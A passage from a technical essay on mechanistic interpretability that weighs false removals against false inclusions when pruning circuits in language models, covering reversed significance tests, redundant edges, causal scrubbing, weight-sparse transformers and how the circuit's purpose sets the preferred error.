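In the earlier example, P, Q and N contribute 3, 2 and −2 to the logit difference. P alone matches the full model's total of 3 only because Q and N cancel. Suppose Q and N can each also be 0 on some input in the region. Closure under concatenation then allows Q to be 0 while N is −2, which gives a total of 1. For any δ below 2, P alone is therefore not patching-robust, and only the circuit with all three components passes. The stricter condition prevents two false removals that ordinary faithfulness would reward.

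Closure under concatenation is a strong requirement because the components of a real network respond to the same input, so some combinations of their values may never occur together. Continuous regions also suit images better than text, because a slightly altered token vector usually does not correspond to any word.

### An illustration of a reversed test for one edge

None of these methods tests each edge of the full graph against a tolerance and deletes it only if there is evidence that its effect is small. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a test could work.

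Let $d_i$ be the KL divergence between the full model's predictions on prompt i and its predictions with one edge ablated. This is never negative, so effects on different prompts cannot cancel out. Let μ be the average of $d_i$ over all the prompts of interest. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: \mu \geq \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_A: \mu < \delta$$

With n prompts, a sample average $\bar d$ and a standard deviation s, the test deletes the edge at the 5% level if

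$$\bar d + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < \delta$$

Suppose that δ is 0.002 nats, $\bar d$ is 0.001 and s is 0.004. An ACDC-style rule with a cutoff of 0.002 would delete the edge at any sample size, because the average is below the cutoff. The reversed test compares δ with an upper limit that depends on the sample size:

| Prompts | Standard error | Upper limit, one edge | Decision | Upper limit, 32,491 edges | Decision |
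|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 | Keep | 0.0047 | Keep |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | Delete | 0.0029 | Keep |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | Delete | 0.0019 | Delete |

The last two columns correct for testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Dividing 5% by the number of edges gives a limit of about 0.00015% per edge, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 4.67. The probability of even one false removal is then at most 5%, when each edge's effect is considered individually.

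The same correction made e-PC almost useless in a sample of 500, but it is much less of a problem here. It raises the number of prompts needed about eightfold, and researchers can usually generate more. Computation is a greater constraint, since testing every edge on 400 prompts requires about 13 million runs of the model. Estimates such as EAP-IG would be faster, but the test would not account for their errors.

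### Choosing which error rate to control

Controlling the false discovery rate would be a poor choice for deletions, although researchers who run many tests often do this instead of controlling the stricter family-wise error rate. Here, a discovery is a deleted edge, so the false discovery rate is the expected share of deletions that are false removals. If 1,041 of 32,491 edges are real, a rule that always deletes every edge and returns an empty circuit would meet a 5% limit, because only 3.2% of its deletions would be false.

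Another way to control the family-wise rate is to fix the order of the tests in advance. *A Family-Level Graphical Gatekeeping Procedure with Iterative Retesting* (2016) describes the classical version, which tests each hypothesis at the full 5% level and stops at the first one it cannot reject. A researcher could rank edges by EAP-IG on separate prompts, test them from weakest to strongest, and delete each one until a test fails to reject, keeping that edge and all the stronger ones. This avoids the multiplier of 4.67, but a single failed rejection ends the pruning. If each negligible edge has a 90% chance of deletion and the results are independent, the procedure deletes only about nine edges on average before it stops.

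In causal discovery, even methods that use interventions tend to control false inclusion rather than false removal. Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, define separate family-wise error rates for the probability of at least one false discovery and the probability of at least one missed discovery. Their guarantee limits false discoveries and depends on the first stage of tests having enough power.

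### Rare effects

The illustration assumes a roughly normal distribution for the sample average, and this assumption can be badly wrong for an edge that matters on few prompts. Suppose that ablating an edge causes a divergence of 2 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and none on the rest. Its average effect is 0.002 nats, so the test should almost never delete it. But a random sample of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no prompt on which the edge matters. The sample average and standard deviation are then zero, so the test deletes the edge.

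A researcher would need to sample about 13,400 prompts to reduce the chance of missing all such prompts to the corrected limit of 0.00015%. Searching for prompts on which an edge has a large effect may be more efficient, but the search changes which prompts the sample represents, so the usual error rate no longer applies.

### Choosing the tolerance and limiting the total loss

A researcher might set δ from the smallest change in the output that would matter, or from the effects of random edges, as Shi and colleagues do. Either choice can be reasonable when removing one edge but far too lenient when removing thousands, because small losses can add up, as they do in ACDC. If edges are interchangeable, the total loss can exceed the sum of their effects measured one at a time.

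One solution is to use the single-edge tests to propose a circuit and then run another reversed test on the whole circuit. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's average divergence from the full model is at least some total tolerance, such as 0.15. Suppose the average divergence on new prompts is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 400 prompts, the upper confidence limit is 0.153, so the researcher cannot yet accept the circuit. With 1,000 prompts, the limit falls to 0.141 and the circuit passes.

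This final test needs no correction for the number of edges, because it tests only one circuit. If the circuit fails, the researcher can restore some edges and try again, but each new attempt requires a further correction. A pass on this test limits the total loss but not the number of false removals, because removing redundant edges may cause no loss.

The result also applies only to one type of ablation and one population of prompts. For example, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the naming or later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when they used signals from altered sentences, but not when they used zeros. A 95% confidence level does not cover that difference or a new kind of prompt, since prompts from 15 templates represent only those templates, however many prompts the researcher generates.

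### Testing edges in groups

Redundant edges show their effect only when several are ablated together. Hadad and colleagues search for what they call blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. In an OR gate with two active signals, neither edge alone is a blocking set, but the pair is.

If the condition for faithfulness is monotonic, a faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set of components that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three components in their image models, which gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the greedy algorithm's circuit matched that bound.

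The smallest circuit still keeps only one edge of each OR gate. A researcher who wants a complete circuit could restore the others by keeping every member of every blocking set that contains no smaller blocking set. The result would include every component of every subset-minimal circuit.

Testing groups of edges is difficult mainly because there are so many groups. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion groups of three. At 1,000 tests per second, testing all pairs would take six days, and testing all groups of three would take about 180 years. Correcting for the number of tests is a much smaller problem, because correcting for all pairs requires less than twice as many prompts per test as correcting for single edges.

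Researchers can run fewer tests by choosing groups selectively. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses only one further test per component, but it finds only backups for the set removed first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* ablates growing sets of the highest-ranked edges and compares each with random sets of the same size. The comparison is useful because ablating any large group of edges may do some damage.

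Another option is to test large blocks of edges and split any block that has too large an effect. If one edge in a block of 1,024 is needed, repeatedly halving the block finds it in about 20 tests. The researcher can delete a block that passes all at once. Because the test measures the block's combined effect, it protects against small losses adding up within the block, and against deleting every edge of an OR gate whose edges all fall inside it. But components can cancel out within a block. Ablating Q and N together leaves the logit difference at 3, so a block that contains both would pass, and the researcher would delete two real components with no sign of an error.

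## Does an extra edge do harm in an explanation?

A rule that guards against false removals is justified only if a false removal is a worse error than a false inclusion. Malinsky argues that it is worse when the graph is used to estimate an effect, because a missing edge is an assumption that may bias the estimate, while an extra edge adds no false assumption and only makes the estimate less precise. A researcher who prunes a circuit to explain a behaviour has no effect to estimate, so each step of this argument needs to be rechecked for explanation.

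In Malinsky's argument, the graph is an input to a later calculation, which can often make up for a false inclusion. For example, if an analyst adjusts for a variable that doesn't affect the outcome, the regression gives it a coefficient close to zero. An explanation usually has no later calculation, because the circuit is itself the result. Readers given only a list of edges can't tell a strong edge from a spurious one. Researchers can partly solve this by printing each edge's measured effect beside it.

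### Leaving out an edge is a claim

A method for testing explanations of neural networks shows exactly what a researcher claims by leaving out an edge. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety organisation, sets out the method. A hypothesis consists of a simplified graph, a description of what each of its nodes computes, and a mapping from those nodes to parts of the model. Two kinds of replacement should then make no difference:

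- If the graph leaves out a connection, the signal on it can come from any other input, chosen at random.
- If a component is supposed to compute some feature of the input, its signal can come from any other input with the same value of that feature.

Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

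$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled between inputs.

A researcher who leaves an edge out of an explanation claims that its signal carries no information relevant to the behaviour. The model may still use the signal. Suppose an output is the sum of two signals, p and q. If q is 5 on every input, replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so the researcher can leave out its edge, even though setting q to zero would lower the output by 5. If q is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the rest, replacing it with its value from a random input changes the output by 2 about half the time, so the claim made by leaving out the edge is false.

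A hypothesis passes trivially if it includes every connection and describes each component by its exact activation, because the only permitted replacements are then identical values and the output cannot change. Each omission permits more replacements, which might change the output. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda describes the null hypothesis as the claim that everything matters. Malinsky's procedure likewise starts with the complete graph.

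Redwood Research's results show how omissions and other specific claims can lower the score. In a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, the basic hypothesis was that only three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. Adding one of two claims about what those heads depend on gave a score of 88% or 84%, depending on the claim, and adding both gave 72%. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, a simple hypothesis scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow through more pathways and made some other refinements.

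These scores are hard to judge, and one of the method's developers later admitted to not knowing what such percentages mean. Including more in a hypothesis also does not always raise its score, since leaving out a component that opposes the right answer can make an explanation look better. But a missing edge is clearly a claim in a circuit, as it is in causal discovery. If the claim is false, readers get a wrong account of how information reaches the output.

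### Two ways to read a kept edge

Whether an extra edge is also a false claim depends on what readers take an edge to mean. In a causal graph used for adjustment, an arrow from W2 to Y means that W2 may affect Y, though the effect may be zero. If readers interpret a circuit the same way, each edge means only that nobody has ruled out an effect, so a spurious edge is uninformative but not false.

This is roughly how causal scrubbing treats extra edges, so it cannot detect them. Suppose an attention head has no influence on the output, but a researcher includes it in the hypothesis and says that it counts commas. The test replaces the head's signal with its signal from another text with the same number of commas. This doesn't change the output, so the hypothesis gets the same score with or without the head. Any other description of the head would also pass.

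Most readers would take the researcher to be making a stronger claim, that the model counts commas and uses the result. Researchers who study circuits also tend to expect every edge to contribute. Shi and colleagues' definition of an ideal circuit excludes redundant edges, and the minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues applied to the naming circuit reflects the same idea. On this reading, a spurious edge is a false statement about the mechanism, and it could lead someone to expect that adding commas to a prompt will change the answer.

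Under both readings, leaving an edge out of a circuit implies that the edge doesn't matter. A circuit that keeps 100 of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small therefore implies 11,511 such claims. If every kept edge must contribute, the circuit also implies 100 claims that an edge does matter, and with a precision of 80%, 20 of those are false.

Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by drawing undecided edges differently, for example with dashed lines. They would calculate a confidence interval for each edge's effect and compare it with the tolerance δ:

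| Interval for the effect | How to draw the edge |
|---|---|
| Entirely above δ | Solid line |
| Includes δ | Dashed line |
| Entirely below δ | Leave it out |

In the earlier illustration of a reversed test, the invented edge's 90% interval includes δ with 25 prompts, so the edge gets a dashed line. With 400 prompts, the whole interval is below δ, so the edge can be removed.

With this notation, keeping a doubtful edge doesn't add a false claim, and Malinsky's premise holds for circuits as well. The premise doesn't hold for the output of methods such as EAP, which return a fixed number of edges with no measure of confidence in each. A dashed edge also contributes nothing to the explanation until someone determines whether it matters.

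### The cost of a larger circuit

In effect estimation, a larger sample makes up for the precision lost by including an extra edge. In an explanation, the main harm is that people find a larger circuit harder to follow. More data can help researchers delete negligible edges, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to understand.

The number of routes through a circuit can grow much faster than its number of edges. If a circuit has five layers of two components each, and every component feeds every component in the next layer, it has 20 edges, counting those from the input and to the output, and 32 routes from input to output. With three components per layer, it has 42 edges and 243 routes. In the extreme case, where no edge is removed, the full graph correctly lists everything that might matter, but researchers already knew it from the model's design.

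The best evidence that small circuits help people understand a model comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, for example from a neuron to a residual stream channel, so it is a much smaller unit than an edge between two attention heads.

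They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They did this by learning which nodes to keep and fixing the others at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well.

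One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and nine edges. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One shows that there is a quotation mark, and the other shows whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

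Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that a circuit has been understood than a low edge count.

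The 16-fold difference is weaker evidence, because Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of edges. They acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy". To check that people could understand the circuits, they interpreted three themselves, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple.

Gao and colleagues' comments on those circuits still give some idea of how quickly extra edges make a circuit harder to find. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by inspecting the components' edges, without any examples of the task. The components of a circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 edges, and they think finding that circuit the same way may be difficult. For the bracket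 circuit, six channels have 283 edges, and further components left out of their description add 1,217. They think tracing this circuit without task data would probably be difficult.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, examines single weights instead of circuit size. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an interpretation of their own, far more than in dense models. This suggests that the edges in sparse models are easier to understand as well as fewer. But the paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits an edge in one circuit may not fit it in another.

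None of this shows that researchers should delete more edges from dense models. When a connection is missing from a sparse model, its weight is zero. A circuit in a dense model needs about 16 times as many edges as one in a sparse model to reach the same loss, so cutting it to the sparse circuit's size would remove edges that the task needs. The smaller circuits come from changing the model, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

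Gao and colleagues also had to finish the pruning by hand. Their algorithm left a few nodes with a negligible effect on the loss, and they removed these to get a clean circuit, which suggests that even a few false inclusions make a circuit harder to read. In the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant components and strengthened others to compensate. They consider this redundancy harmless, but warn that such a step can hide cases where the same components also carry other information. The resulting circuit is easier to read, but it contains false removals by the standard of completeness.

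### Which details belong in an explanation

Strevens (2011), a philosopher of science, argues in *Depth* that a good explanation gives the least detailed causal account that still makes the phenomenon certain, or at least very likely. It leaves out anything that affects how the phenomenon happens but not whether it happens. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes difference-making as a second test that a causal influence must pass before it belongs in the explanation.

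Under Boyle's law, for example, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do, but Strevens argues that the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. He adds that leaving them out can be informative, because readers learn that collisions don't matter here, which they might not have expected. This supports the idea that an omission is a claim, and suggests that it is sometimes correct to omit a real cause.

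On this view, an extra edge can harm an explanation even if it has real influence. Suppose ablating an edge lowers the naming task's logit difference from 3.56 to 3.54. "Mary" still scores higher than "John", so an explanation of why it does should omit the edge, but an explanation of why the difference is exactly 3.56 should include it. The tolerance therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

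But edges that can be removed one at a time without changing the model's answer may change it when they are all removed. If the model has 200 such edges and their effects add up, removing all of them lowers the logit difference by 4, and the model answers "John" instead. Even the least detailed explanation of the result therefore has to mention these edges as a group, though it doesn't have to name each one.

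An OR gate with two active signals raises a related problem, because leaving out details is not always the same as deleting edges. Strevens's standard does not necessarily favour a circuit with a single edge, even though either signal is enough to produce the output. A less specific explanation, that at least one of the signals is active, also guarantees the output. It mentions both edges but says less about each. An ordinary circuit diagram cannot express this explanation because it can only include an edge or leave it out.

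Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend a different standard for explanations that describe a mechanism. They hold that more relevant details make an explanation better. They reject the claim, which critics had said philosophers like them must accept, that more details always make an explanation better.

Their standard gives a good reason to worry about false removals. In the earlier example, P alone reproduced the logit difference because Q and N cancelled out, but an explanation of how the model produces that output has to include Q and N. Without them, nobody would predict that disabling N raises the difference from 3 to 5.

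It is hard to say which details are relevant. Craver and Kaplan tie relevance to a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another. An edge that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally is irrelevant to why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but it may be important to why the model predicts a name rather than a word like "the". Wang and colleagues' logit difference measures only the contrast between the two names. Deleting the edge is therefore correct when explaining the choice between the names, but can be a false removal when explaining why the model predicts a name at all.

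It is also difficult to show that an explanation is complete. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2022) notes that current accounts require all the relevant features of a mechanism without specifying how to show that nothing is missing. It proposes using mathematical simulations to check whether the known parts are sufficient. Circuit faithfulness is a similar check, and P alone would pass it.

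A spurious edge is a defect under both standards, because an edge with no influence makes no difference and is not a relevant detail. Neither standard therefore supports the premise that an extra edge is harmless. The standards differ over real edges that are small, redundant or cancelled by others. Craver and Kaplan's standard gives more reason to keep such edges, and so to require good evidence before deleting one.

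### Several circuits that fit equally well

Malinsky compares an estimated graph with one true graph, but several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

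They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 for the smallest networks to 910,000 for the largest, and no network had exactly one.

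These counts are higher than the number of distinct mechanisms, because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any that just add unneeded parts to a smaller working circuit. But they report that choosing the simplest circuit still leaves more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

For example, suppose four gates feed an output neuron that fires if their signals total at least 2. NAND is the opposite of AND, and "a only" is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0.

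| a, b | OR | NAND | a only | b only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron fires only for the two middle rows, so the network computes XOR. If we ablate "a only" and "b only" by fixing each at its average of 0.25, the totals become 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the network still computes XOR. Fixing OR and NAND at their averages of 0.75 instead gives the same totals. Seven sets of gates reproduce the behaviour when any other gates are fixed at their averages: these two pairs, every set of three, and all four. Only the two pairs are minimal, and they have no gate in common.

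A researcher who reports only OR and NAND would describe the output neuron as an AND gate, which fires when both of its inputs are active. This wrongly suggests that the network would fail without the OR gate. The full network still computes XOR if we fix OR at its average, because the other pair compensates. Reporting only the other pair, with the neuron as an OR gate, leads to similar mistakes.

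Keeping both pairs avoids these false removals and here gives the correct graph, but neither of the two simple descriptions applies to it. The neuron fires when at least two of its four inputs are active, so it is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate over all four. The denser graph needs a new explanation, because combining the two old ones would give a wrong answer.

In other cases, the combined graph may not describe any single mechanism. If a model used one circuit for short sentences and another for long ones, a graph with both sets of edges would suggest that they work together, when no sentence uses them all. Some circuits may also work only when the rest of the network is ablated, and play no part in the intact model. Combining every circuit that works would just produce the full network, because the full network is one of those circuits.

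Researchers could keep the alternatives and show how they are related, for example by listing each minimal circuit separately or by marking which edges can replace each other, as Chen and colleagues do with their OR gates. But a reader can't compare thousands of circuits, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

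It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The networks in these experiments are tiny, and those trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce the number further. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers must use a component's causal effects to justify excluding it. Malinsky's reversed test similarly requires evidence for removing an edge.

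### Which premises survive

Leaving an edge out of a circuit is still a claim that needs evidence. Removing a real edge can still do damage, but it can also be right if the edge makes no difference to what the researcher wants to explain. Extra edges do harm unless the circuit marks which edges are undecided, and even then they make the circuit harder to read.

Without that last premise, the case for dense graphs depends on how bad each error is and how many edges are real. In Malinsky's simulations, about 35 of 45 possible edges were real. At that rate, if we know nothing else about an edge, it is better to keep it unless a false inclusion is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false removal. In GPT-2 small, the naming circuit that people found by hand has 1,041 of 32,491 edges. If that number is roughly right, it is better to keep such an edge only if a false removal is more than about 30 times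 as bad as a false inclusion.

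## How the preferred error depends on what the circuit is for

Whether a false removal is 30 times as bad as a false inclusion depends on what people use the circuit for. An extra edge may waste a few minutes of a reader's time, while a missing edge can make a claim about a model's safety false. The same evidence can therefore justify deleting an edge for one purpose and keeping it for another.

### Setting the cutoff from the costs

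By the cost rule given earlier, an edge is worth keeping if its probability $p$ of being real is above $C_I/(C_I + C_R)$, where $C_I$ is the cost of a false inclusion and $C_R$ the cost of a false removal. If a false removal is nine times as costly as a false inclusion, the researcher should keep every edge with $p$ above 0.1, even though most edges near that cutoff will be spurious. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number changes no decisions, so the researcher only has to state the ratio of the two costs.

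Elkan's version of the rule also allows for the cost of correct decisions. This matters for circuits because even a real edge takes up a reader's time. If every kept edge has a reading cost of r, the cutoff becomes

$$\frac{C_I + r}{C_I + C_R}$$

With $C_I = 1$ and $C_R = 9$, a reading cost of 1 raises the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.2. At a reading cost of 9, no edge would be worth keeping.

Long before circuit discovery, Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the standard of evidence should depend on how serious a mistake would be. He reasoned that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. For example, we want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from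 inductive risk.

One objection is that scientists could report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. For circuits, the objection is partly right, because if researchers publish a probability or an effect for every edge, readers with different purposes can apply different cutoffs. But those numbers still depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, ablation and tolerance, which readers can't undo. Rudner also warned against making such choices "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", which is close to what a researcher does when picking a cutoff because the resulting graph looks readable.

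### The share of edges that are real

Suppose that 320 of a network's 32,000 edges matter. A method that keeps 95% of them, and only 5% of the other 31,680, returns 304 real edges and 1,584 spurious ones. Its precision is 16%. The table compares this with a stricter method on the same network, and with the original error rates on a graph of 12 variables in which half of the 66 possible edges are real:

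| | Real edges kept | Real edges missed | Spurious edges kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 95% recall, 5% of absent edges kept | 304 | 16 | 1,584 | 16% |
| Network, 70% recall, 0.1% of absent edges kept | 224 | 96 | 32 | 88% |
| 12 variables, 95% recall, 5% of absent edges kept | 31 | 2 | 2 | 95% |

In the network, the stricter method misses 80 more real edges but includes about 1,550 fewer spurious ones. The more lenient method is therefore better only if a false removal is more than about 19 times as bad as a false inclusion.

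The 12-variable graph is typical of epidemiology. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, examined 144 published graphs from health research. The median graph had 12 variables and 46% of the possible arrows. These graphs show researchers' assumptions, so the real share may be higher. Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming that an arrow exists between any two variables, because leaving one out is the stronger assumption.

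Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and error costs affect the best decision only through a single ratio. If b is the share of possible edges that are real, that ratio is

$$\frac{b\,C_R}{(1-b)\,C_I}$$

The ratio equals 1 when half of the edges are real and both errors are equally harmful. When only 1% are real, a false removal has to be 99 times as harmful as a false inclusion for the ratio to equal 1.

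The base rate also makes p hard to estimate. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) shows how to express the optimal edge detector for linear causal models in terms of probabilities given the data, but circuit-discovery scores are not probabilities. Researchers could convert them by using models with known circuits to find out what share of edges with a given score are real. That share would be wrong for a model with a different base rate, however. A theorem in Elkan's paper gives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

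$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here b is the base rate of real edges in the test models, p is the probability that the edge is real there, and b′ and p′ are the same quantities in the new model. If 20% of edges are real in the test models, and half of the edges with a certain score are real, p is 0.5. If only 1% of edges are real in the new model, p′ is about 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.1, the researcher should keep such an edge in the test models and delete it in the new model. The formula assumes that real edges have the same distribution of scores in both settings, and that absent edges do too. This may not hold when the test models are small and the new model is a large language model.

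### Proposing hypotheses to test

Researchers often use a circuit as a list of things to investigate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes finding the circuit as a step before forming and testing hypotheses about what its components do. In one early example, ACDC's results suggested that some surprising token positions help GPT-2 small choose correctly gendered pronouns.

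This resembles what Malinsky calls discovery, where he considers precision more important because a false lead can waste an experiment. But experiments on a network are often much cheaper than experiments in genetics. Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to study how GPT-2 small processes grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their circuit linked a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They consider the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. This edge would be misleading in a finished explanation, but it does little harm as a hypothesis, because a researcher can suppress the hunger feature and check whether the "-self" feature changes.

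Checking edges takes much longer when people have to do it. At a precision of 16%, researchers must check about six edges to confirm each real one. A computer can easily run 1,888 ablations, but a person who spent an hour on each edge would need about a year of full-time work.

A false removal does less harm at this stage if researchers save the full ranking, because they can return to it when the first candidates run out. Saving the ranking doesn't help with backups and other redundant edges, whose low scores could keep them near the bottom.

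### Explaining one output to a person

Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires a narrower circuit than studying the behaviour in general. To describe a whole data set, Yin and colleagues rank features by the size of their coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature predicts the output. To explain a single output, they multiply each coefficient by how active the feature was on that prompt. A feature with a coefficient of 0.8 and an activity of 0 then scores 0, while one with a coefficient of 0.1 and an activity of 12 scores 1.2. Leaving the first feature out of this explanation is not a false removal, even though it may be essential to the general mechanism.

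Extra edges are a relatively serious error when a reader has to understand the graph. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers who have found and verified a circuit still have much work to do before people can read it. ADAG groups features with similar patterns of influence into "supernodes", then uses a language model to describe them and check the descriptions.

Grouping features lets a graph include more edges with less added clutter. Thirty features in a fixed order can have up to 435 edges between them, while five groups in a fixed order can have at most 10. However, opposing effects within a group can cancel out, so a drawing that shows only the total may make the group appear to have no effect.

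The preferred error also depends on how the reader will use the explanation. A rejected job applicant may want to know whether a model used gender in its decision. A missing edge from a gender feature would then be much worse than a few irrelevant edges from other features, so one cutoff for the whole graph would be a poor choice.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Yin and colleagues also give an example in which a hidden dependence caused failures on new data. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the features of a language model that processed their biographies. Gender was correlated with profession in the training data but not in the test data. With features from Gemma-2-2B, the classifier's test accuracy was 69.6% overall, but only 4.1% for the group it classified least accurately.

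A circuit that left out the gender features could have hidden this problem. When gender and profession nearly always go together, features for either one may be enough to give the right answer, so ablating the gender features alone might change little. Someone who deleted the gender features' edges for that reason would expect the classifier to work just as well on the new biographies.

An extra edge also leads to wrong predictions, since people may expect a change that never happens. But the mistake will usually be small if the circuit gives the size of each effect and the spurious edge's estimated effect is close to zero. Of the five uses, this one is the closest to effect estimation, because the circuit is an input to a later calculation.

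Unlike an epidemiologist, who has no perfect copy of the population to experiment on, an AI researcher has the full model and can run it on the new inputs. If a computer is making the prediction, there is often no reason to prune. A small circuit is useful when a person wants to work out which inputs are worth trying, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that long lists would cause errors in their model's bracket circuit.

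### Editing or removing a behaviour

Researchers also locate components in order to change what a model does. The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects more than 200 papers on locating and steering components, with applications including safety, bias and more efficient training. When the goal is to disable an unwanted mechanism, a false removal from the circuit leaves part of that mechanism running, and a false inclusion leads the researcher to disable something unrelated.

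Yin and colleagues measured both kinds of damage when they tried to stop their classifier from using gender. They looked through the highest-ranked features in one layer, picked out those related to gender by hand and set them to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, their method selected 55 features:

| | Accuracy on professions | Accuracy for the worst group | Gender predictable from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
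| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 79.5% |
| Gender features set to zero | 77.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Same, with the classifier retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 52.8% |

The last column checks for missed features. Chance is 50%, so little information about gender remained. Accuracy on professions checks for damage. It was only 77.5% immediately after the edit, but retraining the classifier on the remaining features raised it to 95.1%. The edit had therefore left enough information about professions in the features, but the old classifier didn't use it well. This experiment edited features in a single layer, so it doesn't test whether a circuit with many layers would be equally useful.

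How complete the circuit has to be depends on how its edges combine. Suppose four edges can each produce the unwanted behaviour alone, like the inputs to an OR gate. A method that independently finds each edge with 90% probability finds all four only 66% of the time. In the other 34% of cases, the edit leaves at least one edge that can still produce the behaviour. To find all four 95% of the time, the method would need to find each edge with 98.7% probability. If the behaviour needs all four edges together, like the output of an AND gate, disabling any one is enough, and the method will almost certainly find at least one.

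The simple rule doesn't account for this because it treats each edge separately. In the OR gate, overlooking one edge may be as bad as overlooking all four. *Decision Theoretic Foundations of Graphical Model Selection* (2013) instead assigns losses to whole graphs, with different penalties for those that are too complex and those that are too simple. In one of its examples, two graphs are equally probable given the data, but one has a lower expected loss. A researcher could use the same approach for a small group of edges suspected of being substitutes, though not for every possible subgraph of a language model.

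Disabling an edge that belongs in the circuit can still be a mistake, because the edge may also contribute to other behaviours. To edit the network, a researcher therefore needs to know what else each component does, as well as which components cause the unwanted behaviour. One sensible approach is to disable a sparse set of edges first, test both the unwanted behaviour and unrelated tasks, and disable more only if the unwanted behaviour persists. This corrects many false removals, but only those that affect the tested prompts.

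### Arguing that nothing else is there

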